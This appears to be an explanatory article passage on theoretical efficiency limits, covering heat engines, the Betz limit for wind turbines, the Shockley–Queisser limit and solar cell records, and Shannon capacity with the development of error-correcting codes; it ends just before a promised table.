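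For temperatures of 1,844 and 288 kelvin, the formula gives 60.5%, which is much closer to the efficiency of real plants than the Carnot limit of 84.4%. But the best plants exceed it, so it cannot be a strict bound. One reason is that owners pay for fuel and don't need to run their plants at maximum power. *Efficiency at maximum power of low dissipation Carnot engines* (Esposito, Kawai and colleagues, 2010) lists 13 power plants with their temperatures and observed efficiencies. For Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear plant, the formula gives 29% and the observed efficiency was 35%. For Calder Hall, an early British nuclear plant, the formula gives 28% and the observed efficiency was 19%.

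Even engines that do run at maximum power can exceed the Curzon–Ahlborn efficiency. For engines that waste less energy per cycle the more slowly they run, Esposito and colleagues found that efficiency at maximum power can lie anywhere between *η*/2 and *η*/(2 − *η*), where *η* is the Carnot limit. With a limit of 84.4%, that range is 42% to 73%. An engine's efficiency within the range depends on where it creates entropy, and equals the Curzon–Ahlborn value when the hot and cold stages contribute equally. *True nature of the Curzon-Ahlborn efficiency* (Apertet, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2016) explains that the location matters because the engine can reuse heat from friction that returns to the hot side, but not heat that reaches the cold side.

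Curzon and Ahlborn did not need equal contributions, however. *Beyond low-dissipation regime* (Izumida, 2026) explains the apparent contradiction. For small temperature differences, efficiency at maximum power is about half the Carnot limit in a wide class of engines. The next term in the approximation depends on how heat flows. If the flow is proportional to the temperature difference, as Curzon and Ahlborn assumed, their value holds even when heat passes more easily on one side than on the other. Under another commonly studied law, it holds only if the two sides conduct heat equally well. The formula is therefore a useful estimate that depends on a model of the engine, while the Carnot limit follows from the second law and the two temperatures alone.

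### The Betz limit

A wind turbine takes kinetic energy from moving air by slowing it down. It cannot take all the energy, because air that stopped completely would block the air behind it. But a rotor that hardly slows the air gains hardly any energy. The turbine captures the most energy between these extremes, and the German physicist Albert Betz published the calculation of this maximum in 1919.

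Suppose wind of speed *v* and density *ρ* approaches a rotor that sweeps an area *A*. The air slows to *v*(1 − *a*) at the rotor and to a lower speed *w* far behind it. The force on the rotor equals the momentum the air loses each second, and the power the rotor extracts equals that force times the air's speed at the rotor. The power must also equal the kinetic energy the air loses each second. The two expressions agree only if the speed at the rotor is the average of *v* and *w*, so *w* = *v*(1 − 2*a*).

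The mass of air passing through each second is *ρAv*(1 − *a*), and each kilogram loses ½*v*²[1 − (1 − 2*a*)²] of kinetic energy, which simplifies to ½*v*² × 4*a*(1 − *a*). Multiplying the two gives

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho A v^3 \times 4a(1-a)^2$$

The first factor, ½*ρAv*³, is the power of undisturbed wind crossing the same area. The second, the power coefficient *C*ₚ, is the share of that power the rotor captures. Its derivative, 4(1 − *a*)(1 − 3*a*), is zero at *a* = 1/3, where *C*ₚ reaches its maximum of 16/27, or 59.3%.

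At this optimum, the air that passes through the rotor ends up at a third of its original speed, so it gives up eight-ninths of its kinetic energy. But only two-thirds as much air passes through as would cross the same area with no rotor there, because the rest flows around the outside. The rotor therefore captures two-thirds of eight-ninths, or 16/27, of the energy that would otherwise cross that area. Most of the energy it doesn't capture stays in the wind, whereas the energy a motor fails to deliver becomes heat.

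The derivation assumes a smooth, steady flow without friction and a rotor that acts evenly over its whole area. It doesn't depend on blade shape or materials, so improving them can't raise the limit. A funnel-shaped duct around the rotor can raise it by drawing in air from a wider area, but most of the gain disappears if efficiency is calculated using the area of the whole structure instead of the rotor alone.

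Large commercial wind turbines reach 75–80% of the Betz limit at their best wind speeds, a power coefficient of about 0.44–0.47. They lose energy to drag on the blades, air leaking around the blade tips, and the swirl that the rotor leaves in the air behind it. The generator and any gearbox lose a few percent more.

A wind turbine reaches its peak power coefficient only in moderate winds. Once it reaches its rated power, it turns its blades to let more of the wind's energy pass, which protects the generator and the structure. Doubling the wind speed multiplies the wind's power by eight, so a turbine that holds its output constant captures one-eighth as large a share of the wind's energy. Designers accept this because strong winds are rare, and a generator big enough to use them fully would run below capacity most of the time.

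### Larger rotors and taller towers

The power coefficient has little room to improve, but a turbine's power is also proportional to the rotor's area and the cube of the wind speed. Doubling a rotor's diameter quadruples its area. Taller towers reach faster wind, because friction with the ground or sea slows the air near the surface.

Two reference designs, one from 2009 rated at 5 megawatts and one from 2020 rated at 15 megawatts, show how much each factor has contributed. Researchers use reference designs because manufacturers keep the details of their own turbines confidential. The power coefficients for both designs come from simulations and exclude energy losses in the generator.

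| | 2009 design | 2020 design |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power coefficient | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| Rotor diameter | 126 m | 240 m |
| Height of the rotor's centre | 90 m | 150 m |
| Rotor power in a wind of 10 m/s | 3.7 MW | 13.5 MW |

The power coefficient rose by about 1.5%, while the rotor's area grew 3.6-fold. The last row uses the same wind speed for both designs, so it leaves out the benefit of height. By a common rule of thumb, wind speed increases with the seventh root of height. The wind at 150 metres would then be about 8% faster than at 90 metres and carry about 24% more power per square metre.

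Commercial turbines have grown in the same way. The first offshore wind farm, which opened at Vindeby in Denmark in 1991, had 450-kilowatt turbines with 35-metre rotors. Vestas now sells a 15-megawatt turbine with a 236-metre rotor. Its rated power is 33 times as high and its rotor area about 45 times as large, so the larger area is more than enough to explain the higher power.

The Betz limit doesn't limit rotor size, but larger rotors are harder to build. Scaling up every part of a turbine equally would increase its power with the square of the rotor diameter and its mass with the cube, so doubling the diameter would double the material needed per kilowatt. Manufacturers have avoided part of this increase by making blades lighter and more flexible.

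## Solar cells and the Shockley–Queisser limit

A solar cell turns light directly into electricity. A cell with one light-absorbing material can convert at most 33.7% of ordinary sunlight. This is called the Shockley–Queisser limit, after the physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser, who published the calculation in 1961. The best silicon cells now exceed 28%, close to silicon's own limit of about 29.4%. The Shockley–Queisser limit doesn't apply to cells that stack two materials, and some of these have passed 33.7%.

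### How a solar cell works

Most solar cells are made of silicon, a semiconductor. Electrons in a semiconductor are either bound between atoms or free to move through the crystal, and the band gap is the minimum energy needed to free a bound electron. Silicon's band gap is 1.12 electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves across a difference of one volt.

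Light arrives in photons, whose energy depends on colour. Violet photons carry about 3.1 eV, red ones about 1.8 eV and infrared ones less. A photon with more energy than the band gap can free an electron, leaving a vacancy called a hole that moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Photons with less energy pass through.

A free electron eventually falls back into a hole, a process called recombination, and its energy can then no longer be used as electricity. The cell therefore has to separate electrons and holes quickly. Manufacturers add different impurities to two regions of the crystal, forming a p–n junction, so that electrons leave through one contact and holes through the other. The electrons then travel through an external circuit, where they do useful work, and rejoin the holes.

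The number of absorbed photons sets the maximum current, and the band gap sets the maximum voltage. If a plain wire joins the contacts, the current is highest but the voltage is zero, so the cell delivers no power. If nothing joins them, the voltage rises until electrons recombine as fast as light frees them, and no current flows. The cell delivers the most power between these two conditions, at a voltage a little below the open-circuit value.

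### The detailed-balance calculation

In *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells* (1961), Shockley and Queisser considered an ideal cell in which electrons and holes recombine only by emitting light. No cell can avoid this radiative recombination, because anything that absorbs light must also emit it. According to DelftX's textbook *Solar Energy*, they were the first to derive an efficiency limit from physical assumptions alone, without measured constants.

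The textbook derivation treats the mismatch between sunlight and the band gap separately from the light the cell emits. The numbers below are for a cell with a band gap of 1.34 eV at 300 kelvin (27°C), under the standard test spectrum for sunlight at ground level, which delivers 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. The cell absorbs every photon with energy above the gap and none below it, and each absorbed photon frees one electron.

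About 30% of the sunlight's power arrives in photons with less than 1.34 eV, which the cell cannot use. The other photons carry about 2.0 eV on average. An electron that receives 2.0 eV keeps only the 1.34 eV of the gap and loses the other 0.66 eV to the crystal as heat, typically within a few trillionths of a second. This heat loss takes another 23% of the sunlight's power and leaves 47%. A cell at absolute zero could in principle deliver all of that 47%, since it would emit no light of its own.

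A cell at room temperature does emit light. In a dark room at the same temperature, it absorbs a little thermal radiation from the walls and, by detailed balance, emits exactly as much. For this cell the exchange is tiny, equivalent to a current *J*₀ of about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ amperes per square centimetre. But a cell that produces a voltage *V* contains far more free electrons and holes than one in the dark, and its emission is greater by a factor of *e*^(*qV*/*kT*), where *q* is the charge of an electron, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, every additional 0.06 volts multiplies the emission by ten. The current left for the external circuit is

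$$J(V) = J_{sc} - J_0\left(e^{qV/kT} - 1\right)$$

where *J*ₛ꜀ is the current from all the absorbed sunlight, here about 35 milliamperes per square centimetre. At 1.08 volts the cell emits as many photons as it absorbs, and no current is left. The power, *V* × *J*(*V*), peaks at about 0.987 volts. There the cell re-emits about 2.5% of the photons it absorbs and delivers 34.1 milliamperes, so its output is 0.987 × 34.1, or 33.7 milliwatts per square centimetre. That is 33.7% of the incoming sunlight.

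| Where the sunlight's power goes | Share |
|---|---|
| Photons below the band gap | about 30% |
| Photon energy above the band gap, lost as heat | about 23% |
| Voltage lower than the band gap would allow | about 12% |
| Light the cell emits | about 1% |
| Electricity | 33.7% |

The emitted light carries away little energy, but it keeps the voltage from going any higher. At 1.05 volts, the cell would re-emit about 30% of the photons it absorbs.

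### The best band gap

A wider band gap gives a higher voltage but lets more photons pass through, so efficiency is highest at a moderate gap. *A Silicon-Singlet Fission Parallel Tandem Solar Cell Exceeding 100 % External Quantum Efficiency* (2015) reports that as the gap widens from 0.8 to 2.5 eV, the calculated maximum current falls by a factor of nine while the open-circuit voltage rises by a factor of less than four.

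The 1961 calculation gave a maximum efficiency of 30%, for a band gap of 1.1 eV. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) explains that the calculation approximated the sun as a black body, an ideal glowing object, at 6,000 kelvin. Later researchers obtained a higher limit, 33.7% at 1.34 eV, by replacing this approximation with the standard solar spectrum, which includes the effect of the atmosphere.

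The exact position of the optimum matters little. *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements by Intuitive Approaches* (2014) found a maximum of 33.3% at 1.14 eV, and limits of about 30% or more for any gap between 0.91 and 1.57 eV. Water vapour in the air absorbs bands of infrared light just below both 1.14 and 1.34 eV, so a cell with either gap loses few photons by not absorbing those bands. The efficiency curve therefore has two peaks of almost the same height, and small differences between calculations can determine which is higher.

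### Why silicon has a lower limit

Silicon's band gap is close to the lower-energy peak, and its detailed-balance limit is about 33%. Auger recombination, which occurs even in a perfect silicon crystal, lowers the actual limit to about 29.4%. In this process, an electron falls into a hole and passes its energy to another free electron or hole instead of emitting a photon. That particle then loses the energy as heat.

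Auger recombination occurs in every semiconductor, but it matters more in silicon because silicon absorbs and emits light weakly. An electron in silicon can cross the gap only if the crystal's vibrations change its momentum at the same time. A silicon cell therefore has to be around a tenth of a millimetre thick to absorb most of the usable light, while strongly absorbing materials need only a few thousandths of a millimetre. Radiative recombination is also slow in silicon, so electrons and holes build up to high densities before it balances the incoming light. Auger recombination involves three particles at once, so its rate grows roughly as the cube of their density, and at these densities it is faster than radiative recombination.

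Auger recombination mainly reduces the cell's voltage. An ideal silicon cell would have an open-circuit voltage of about 0.88 volts in the detailed-balance calculation, and Auger recombination lowers this to about 0.76. A thinner cell contains less silicon in which electrons can recombine, but it also absorbs less light. The 29.4% limit is for a cell about 0.11 millimetres thick, which is the best compromise.

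This limit depends on measured properties of silicon, so it is less certain than the Shockley–Queisser limit. Estimates have ranged from about 29% to 29.8% as researchers have measured Auger recombination more accurately. Records are now above 28%, so a revision of half a percentage point would considerably change the room left for improvement.

### How close the best cells have come

The newest silicon record is 28.29%, which the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced in September 2026. Casey (2026), in *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*, reports that the German institute ISFH certified the result, the company's third record of the year. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reports in *28.29%！隆基晶硅电池效率再破世界纪录* (2026) that the cell reaches 96.2% of silicon's theoretical limit. The table compares this cell with the best cells made of two other materials. Gallium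 arsenide is an expensive semiconductor used mainly in space, and perovskites are a family of crystals, usually containing lead, that manufacturers can deposit as thin films from solution.

| Material | Band gap | Limit | Record | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 1.12 eV | 29.4% | 28.29% (2026) | 96% |
| Gallium arsenide | 1.42 eV | about 33% | 29.1% (2018) | 88% |
| Perovskite | about 1.5 eV | about 32% | 28.0% (2026) | 88% |

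Gallium arsenide has the highest efficiency of the three, but silicon is the closest to its own limit. If silicon's limit were the 33% that detailed balance alone allows, its record would be only about 85% of the limit, slightly behind the other two. Most of the gap between silicon's record and the Shockley–Queisser limit therefore comes from a property of the material that better manufacturing can't change.

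Gallium arsenide and perovskites emit light well, so Auger recombination barely lowers their limits. They still fall short of those limits largely because of defects where electrons recombine without emitting light, along with reflection and electrical resistance. Shockley and Queisser also calculated the efficiency of cells in which only a fixed fraction of recombination is radiative. If that fraction is one-tenth, the voltage falls by about 0.06 volts, which would lower the efficiency of the ideal 1.34 eV cell by about two percentage points. A cell near its limit must therefore also emit light well, so engineers look for materials and mirrors that would make an efficient LED.

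Record figures also depend on how laboratories measure them. Martin Green of the University of New South Wales leads the group that compiles the standard tables of solar cell records. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) describes the tables' 68th version, which lists a LONGi silicon cell at 28.1%. The laboratory measured this cell with a mask over its edges, where efficiency is lower. Another LONGi cell, measured without a mask, reached 27.8%. The difference of 0.3 points is about a quarter of the distance between 28.1% and silicon's limit.

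Progress on silicon cells has not yet slowed much as they approach their efficiency limit. LONGi's record was 26.81% in November 2022, 2.6 percentage points below the 29.4% limit. Less than four years later, the gap was 1.1 points. Recent cells have both sets of contacts on the back, so no metal shades the front. Coatings on the silicon reduce recombination at its surfaces. Even if engineers eliminated every remaining defect, a silicon cell's output would rise by only about 4%.

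### Designs that drop an assumption

The Shockley–Queisser limit is a conditional limit, and its assumptions indicate how to exceed it. Four of them correspond to alternative designs:

| Assumption | Design that drops it | Limit for that design |
|---|---|---|
| The cell has one band gap | Stacked junctions | About 68% with infinitely many |
| Sunlight is not concentrated | Lenses or mirrors | About 41% for one junction |
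| Each photon frees one electron | Carrier multiplication | About 44% |
| Electrons lose their excess energy before leaving | Hot-carrier cell | About 66% |

These figures come from calculations that model sunlight slightly differently, so small differences between them mean little. All but the one for concentrated light are for ordinary sunlight.

A stacked cell has a wide-gap material on top, which absorbs the high-energy photons and lets the others through to a material with a narrower gap. High-energy photons then give up less of their energy as heat, and the lower cell can use photons that the upper one misses. Each added junction brings a smaller gain:

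| Number of junctions | Ordinary sunlight | Fully concentrated sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 41% |
| 2 | 43% | 56% |
| Infinitely many | 68% | 87% |

This table treats the sun as a black body, so its first entry is 31% rather than 33.7%. With infinitely many junctions, every photon would meet a band gap that matched its energy, so none would pass through unused or carry excess energy. But the cells would still emit light, and their voltages would still be lower than their band gaps. Even the 87% is below the 95% Carnot limit for a heat source at 6,000 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, because a cell under fully concentrated light sends some of that light back towards the sun.

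Concentration helps because sunlight arrives from a small disc in the sky, while an ordinary cell emits light in all directions. Lenses or mirrors can in principle concentrate sunlight about 46,000 times, at which point light reaches the cell from every direction in which it emits. The current rises in proportion to the concentration, and the voltage rises by 0.28 volts at this maximum. Real systems use far less concentration because strong currents heat the wiring and the cell. They also need clear skies and a mechanism to track the sun.

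In carrier multiplication, one photon with at least twice the band-gap energy frees two electrons instead of freeing one and losing the excess energy as heat. *A Silicon-Singlet Fission Parallel Tandem Solar Cell* reported a cell that does this with pentacene, an organic material in which the energy of one absorbed photon can split in two. At the colour pentacene absorbs best, the cell's external quantum efficiency was above 100%, meaning it delivered more electrons than it received photons. Energy is still conserved because each electron leaves with less than half the photon's energy. The cell's power efficiency was far below that of an ordinary silicon cell.

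A hot-carrier cell would extract electrons before they pass their excess energy to the crystal. This must happen so quickly that nobody has yet built a hot-carrier cell that outperforms a conventional one.

The Shockley–Queisser limit for a given band gap is not a strict upper bound for every material, even with one junction and ordinary sunlight. Shockley and Queisser assumed that a cell absorbs every photon above its band gap, which also maximizes the light it emits. *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework* (2017) shows that a thin cell with a narrow gap can exceed the calculated limit for that gap if it lets some of these photons through. The cell loses a little current but gains voltage, much as if its gap were wider.

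### Perovskite–silicon tandem cells

The tandem cell, a stack of two junctions, is the closest of these designs to large-scale use. It usually consists of a perovskite layer on a silicon cell. Manufacturers can adjust the perovskite's band gap by changing its composition, and a band gap of about 1.7 eV suits a silicon cell beneath it.

A perovskite-silicon tandem cell outperforms silicon alone because it produces a higher voltage. In ordinary sunlight, an ideal silicon cell produces about 44 milliamperes per square centimetre at an open-circuit voltage of 0.88 volts, if Auger recombination is ignored. A perovskite layer on top absorbs about half the photons, so each layer produces 22 milliamperes per square centimetre. The layers are usually connected in series, so the same current flows through both and their voltages add up to about 2.28 volts. Multiplying current by voltage gives about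 50 milliwatts per square centimetre for the tandem and 39 for silicon alone, a gain of roughly 30%.

When the layers are connected in series, the one that produces less current limits the other. The currents match only for a particular mix of colours, and the mix in sunlight changes with the time of day and cloud cover. Connecting the layers in parallel, as in the pentacene cell, avoids this problem but requires their voltages to match instead.

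In November 2023, LONGi announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 33.9% and described it as the first to surpass the 33.7% limit. It was the first perovskite–silicon cell to do so, but stacks of more expensive semiconductors had passed that figure years earlier. None of these cells broke the Shockley–Queisser limit, because each junction still loses energy in the ways that Shockley and Queisser described. Stacking changes the range of photons that each junction handles.

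The tandem record has since risen to 35.5%, certified by the European Solar Test Installation and announced in July 2026. LONGi (2026) gives the limit for this type of cell as up to 43%, so the record is about 83% of the limit. The remaining gap of 7.5 percentage points is nearly seven times silicon's. That explains much of the industry's interest in tandems, even though silicon cells are cheaper and more mature.

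### From laboratory cells to commercial modules

Most efficiency records are for single cells, but customers buy modules, which are panels of connected cells behind glass. A module is less efficient than its cells because the frame and the spaces between cells produce no electricity, the glass reflects some light and the wiring has resistance. Very small cells are also easier to make efficient than large ones, because current travels only a short distance and only a tiny area has to be free of defects.

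The following results, from the 2026 tables, show how efficiency falls as devices get larger:

| Type | Cell | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) |
| Perovskite–silicon tandem | 35.2% (1 cm²); 34.3% (261 cm²) | 31.4% (0.17 m²); 29.4% (1.7 m²) |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 22.1% (0.08 m²); 19.3% (0.72 m²) |

The efficiency gap between the best cell and the best full-sized module is less than two percentage points for silicon and almost nine for perovskite. The best perovskite cell, made at Hainan University, is nearly as efficient as the best silicon cell, but it is the smallest size eligible for the tables, so its efficiency is little guide to that of panels. The large tandem module already matches 29.4%, the theoretical limit for a silicon cell of any size.

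An even more efficient module uses three junctions made from germanium and compounds related to gallium arsenide. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany raised its efficiency from 34.2% to 34.4% in the first half of 2026. According to Semiconductor Today's *Fraunhofer ISE raises its solar module efficiency record to 34.4%*, the cells were originally for spacecraft, and the module is only 833 square centimetres, about the size of a large sheet of paper. The project aims to make such cells cheaper for aircraft and vehicles, where space is limited.

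Modules on sale are less efficient than the record modules of their type. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* mentions a 25.2%-efficient silicon module that LONGi launched in June 2026. According to LONGi, another of its modules had led a ranking of mass-produced panels in April, at 25%. In September, LONGi said it had begun mass-producing modules with its newest type of silicon cell, but Casey noted that the company did not say whether they were on sale.

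A 29.4% tandem module of the same size as the 25.2% silicon one would produce about 17% more power. That would spread the cost of land, frames and installation over more electricity, provided the tandem lasted. Silicon panels usually carry warranties of 25 years or more, but moisture, heat and light can degrade perovskites much sooner. Efficiency records don't measure durability or cost per watt, which has fallen far more than efficiency has risen.

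## Error-correcting codes and Shannon capacity

The theoretical limit for error-correcting codes is the channel capacity, the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel with an error rate as low as desired. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the limit exists and that codes can approach it, and engineers then took about 50 years to build codes that did. Codes in everyday use remain further from the limit than the best designs.

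### Redundancy and a small code

A channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, such as a cable or a radio link. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 bits per second, and noise flips 1% of them at random. The sender can add redundancy, which means extra symbols that help the receiver find and repair errors. Ordinary English is redundant too, which is why readers can correct most misprints.

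The simplest code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. This cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, but the data rate falls to a third. Five copies cut the error rate to about 1 in 100,000 and reduce the data rate to a fifth of the original.

Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Labs, found a more economical code that adds three check bits to every four data bits. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit block. The sender chooses the other three bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

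| Positions in the group | Value if the count is odd |
|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 |

The code turns the data 1011 into 0110011. If noise flips the sixth bit, the receiver gets 0110001 and finds an odd count in the first two groups. The values of those groups, 4 and 2, add up to 6, the position of the error. The code corrects any single error in a block, and four of every seven bits sent are data. It can't correct two errors in one block, which happen in about 0.2% of blocks on this channel.

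### Shannon's theorem

Shannon proved that at any data rate below the channel's capacity, there are codes with an error rate as low as desired, and that no code can achieve this above capacity. An error rate close to zero therefore doesn't require a data rate close to zero, although these examples suggest that it does.

The capacity of the example channel is 919 bits per second rather than 990, because the 1% of bits that are wrong are in unknown positions. A 1% chance of error has an entropy of 0.081 bits per bit sent, so locating the errors takes 81 bits of information per second.

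Counting the possible blocks gives the same answer. Noise usually flips about ten bits in a block of 1,000, in one of roughly 2⁸¹ likely patterns. Each codeword, a block the sender is allowed to use, can therefore arrive in about 2⁸¹ forms. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ blocks exist, so the receiver can tell apart about 2⁹¹⁹ codewords, and choosing one of them conveys 919 bits.

To show that the bound is tight, Shannon considered codewords chosen at random. At any rate below capacity, the chance that a received block could also have come from a wrong codeword falls towards zero as the blocks get longer. This chance is an average over all random codes, so at least one code must do as well.

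The proof shows that good codes exist but not how to build a practical one. Costello and Forney (2006) note in *Channel Coding*, a history of the field, that almost all random codes perform essentially as well as the best ones. The difficulty is decoding them. A receiver that compared a 1,000-bit block with every codeword would need about 2⁹¹⁹ comparisons.

### The capacity formula and the minimum energy per bit

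For a channel of bandwidth *B* with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, the capacity is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

The formula assumes a limit on average signal power and white Gaussian noise, which is random and equally strong at every frequency. With a bandwidth of 1 megahertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 9.97 million bits per second.

Engineers usually express power ratios in decibels (dB). The value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a factor of 1,000 is 30 dB, a factor of two is about 3 dB and an increase of 1% is about 0.04 dB.

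The formula also sets a minimum energy per bit. Let *E*_b be the signal energy spent on each bit and *N*₀ the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. A link running at capacity has *S* = *E*_b*C* and *N* = *N*₀*B*. If its spectral efficiency, *C*/*B*, is *η*, the formula becomes *η* = log₂(1 + *ηE*_b/*N*₀), which rearranges to

$$\frac{E_b}{N_0} = \frac{2^{\eta} - 1}{\eta}$$

This ratio is about 102 at 10 bits per second per hertz, 1.5 at 2 and exactly 1 at 1. As *η* approaches zero, 2^*η* approaches 1 + *η* ln 2, so the ratio approaches ln 2, which is 0.693, or −1.59 decibels. No code can work reliably at a lower ratio. A sender can approach this minimum only by spreading its data over more and more bandwidth, which suits space probes because they have little power but plenty of bandwidth.

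### From early codes to NASA's standard

The table shows how far each scheme was from the limit at its spectral efficiency. The first five rows are for an error rate of about 1 bit in 100,000, and the last is for 1 in a million.

| Scheme | Distance from the limit | Power relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| 31-bit Hamming code | about 7.5 dB | 5.6 times |
| 23-bit Golay code | about 7.2 dB | 5.2 times |
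| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.5 dB | 1.12 times |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

The last two distances are measured from the limit for two-level signals, which for these codes is about 0.2 dB above the general limit.

The Golay code, published shortly after Shannon's theorem, saves 2.3 dB of energy per bit compared with no coding. But it uses almost twice the bandwidth, which also lowers the Shannon limit on energy per bit, so the code is hardly any closer to the limit. Early codes performed poorly partly because they were short. Their decoders also rounded each received signal to 0 or 1 before correcting errors, discarding information about which bits were doubtful. This rounding typically raises the energy needed by 2–3 dB.

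By 1971 some specialists thought the field was finished. Ned Weldon gave a talk at a workshop in Florida that became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs, who later led a company that made decoders, responded by holding up an integrated circuit and saying it was the future of coding. Codes were still several decibels short of the theoretical limit, but Costello and Forney suggest that Weldon was right about one approach, codes built from algebra, which had reached diminishing returns.

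NASA's 1970s standard combined two codes, with the second correcting errors that the first left behind. When the Galileo probe's main antenna failed to open, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft with a more elaborate version that needed about 10 dB less energy per bit than uncoded transmission.

### Turbo codes and iterative decoding

In 1993 Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came within 0.5 dB of the two-level limit and took about as much effort to decode as NASA's standard code. Many specialists assumed the results contained a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed them within a year.

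A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of check bits, one computed from the data in their original order and the other from the same data in scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates the probability that each data bit is a 1. The second improves these estimates with its own check bits and returns them to the first. Each decoder passes on only the evidence added by its own check bits, so that the other doesn't count its own earlier estimates as new evidence. The name comes from the turbocharger, which feeds an engine's exhaust energy back into it.

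Robert Gallager had invented another family of codes with iterative decoding, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, by the early 1960s. They use even-count checks like Hamming's, but in blocks of thousands of bits, with each check covering only a few. Suppose one check covers three bits, and the received signal gives them probabilities of 5%, 90% and 45% of being a 1. The number of 1s must be even, so the third bit must be a 1 if exactly one of the other two is. The probability of that is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. Combining this with the 45% from the signal raises the third bit's probability to about 83%. The decoder does this for every check, then repeats the process with the new probabilities until every count is even or it reaches a set number of rounds.

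LDPC codes were too complex for the electronics of the 1960s, and researchers largely ignored them until the mid-1990s. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001) designed a code that they calculated would come within 0.0045 dB of the two-level limit, or about 0.1% in power, with infinitely long blocks. In simulations, a somewhat simpler code with blocks of 10 million bits came within 0.04 dB.

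### Polar codes

Turbo and LDPC codes came close to capacity in calculations and simulations. When Costello and Forney wrote in 2006, LDPC codes had been proved to get arbitrarily close only on the erasure channel, where each symbol either arrives correctly or is lost. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) introduced polar codes, which provably reach capacity on a much wider class of channels with two input symbols. With polar codes, the work of encoding and decoding a block of *N* bits grows only as *N* log *N*.

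The method turns identical channels into unequal ones. For example, a sender can transmit two bits over a channel that loses half of its symbols. The first symbol is the sum of the bits (0 if they are equal, 1 if not), and the second symbol is the second bit alone. The receiver can recover the first bit only if both symbols arrive, so recovery fails 75% of the time. Once the receiver knows the first bit, either symbol is enough to recover the second, so recovery fails only 25% of the time. As *Polarization for arbitrary discrete memoryless channels* (2009) explains, the total capacity stays the same. Repeating the step makes almost every resulting channel either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the share of nearly perfect ones approaches the original capacity. The sender puts data on the nearly perfect channels and fixed bits that the receiver already knows on the rest.

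At practical block lengths, polar codes are often further from capacity than LDPC codes. But *Long Polar vs. LDPC Codes under Complexity-Constrained Decoding* (2025) finds that the two perform similarly when the decoder's computation is limited.

### Why deployed systems keep a gap

Shannon's capacity is a limit for blocks that can be as long as necessary, so it is a loose bound for short ones. Phone calls need short blocks, because at a million bits per second a block of 10 million bits takes ten seconds to arrive. Many messages are only a few hundred bits long.

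Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, calculated how much short blocks cost. For blocks of *n* symbols and an acceptable failure rate *ε*, the highest possible rate is approximately

$$R \approx C - \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\,Q^{-1}(\varepsilon)$$

The channel dispersion, *V*, measures how much the noise varies from symbol to symbol. *Q*⁻¹(*ε*) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability *ε*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 3.09.

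A channel that flips 11% of its bits has a capacity of 0.50 and a dispersion of 0.89. With blocks of 1,000 bits, the penalty is √(0.89/1,000) × 3.09, or 0.092, so the highest rate is about 0.41:

| Block length | Highest rate | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.49 | 98% |

The penalty exists because noise flips more bits in some blocks than in others. It flips an average of 110 bits in a block of 1,000, but a code that fails only once in 1,000 blocks must be able to correct about 140. The share of flipped bits varies less in longer blocks, so the penalty shrinks, but halving it requires blocks four times as long.

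This finite-length limit is conditional, and it can change how a code is assessed. Polyanskiy and colleagues examined a family of LDPC codes that appeared to improve with block length when measured against capacity, but the codes' performance was roughly constant relative to the best possible rate at each length. Most of the apparent improvement came from longer blocks rather than better codes.

Decoders also use time and energy. *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G* (Bezner, Cil and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chip with capped power can decode twice as fast only if it uses half as much energy per bit. Practical decoders therefore store probabilities with four or five bits of precision and stop after a limited number of rounds. Bezner and colleagues no longer regard the power a code saves as the main measure of its quality.

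These other measures are still improving. 5G phone networks use LDPC codes for data and polar codes for control messages. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 5G's LDPC code with a proposed successor. In simulations, the new code needed up to 34.5% less computation at the same signal strength, but performed about the same as the old one when the decoder could run for many rounds.

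Another part of the gap comes from the shape of the signal. To reach capacity, a sender must use strong signal levels less often than weak ones, but 5G uses all its levels equally often, which can lose up to 1.53 dB. Shafi and colleagues found that adjusting how often each level is used recovers 1.0–1.4 dB for signals with 256 or more combinations of levels.

### What the limit left open

Capacity limits the data rate for a given bandwidth, power and noise level, and engineers can change all three. The table starts from the earlier example of 1 megahertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise:

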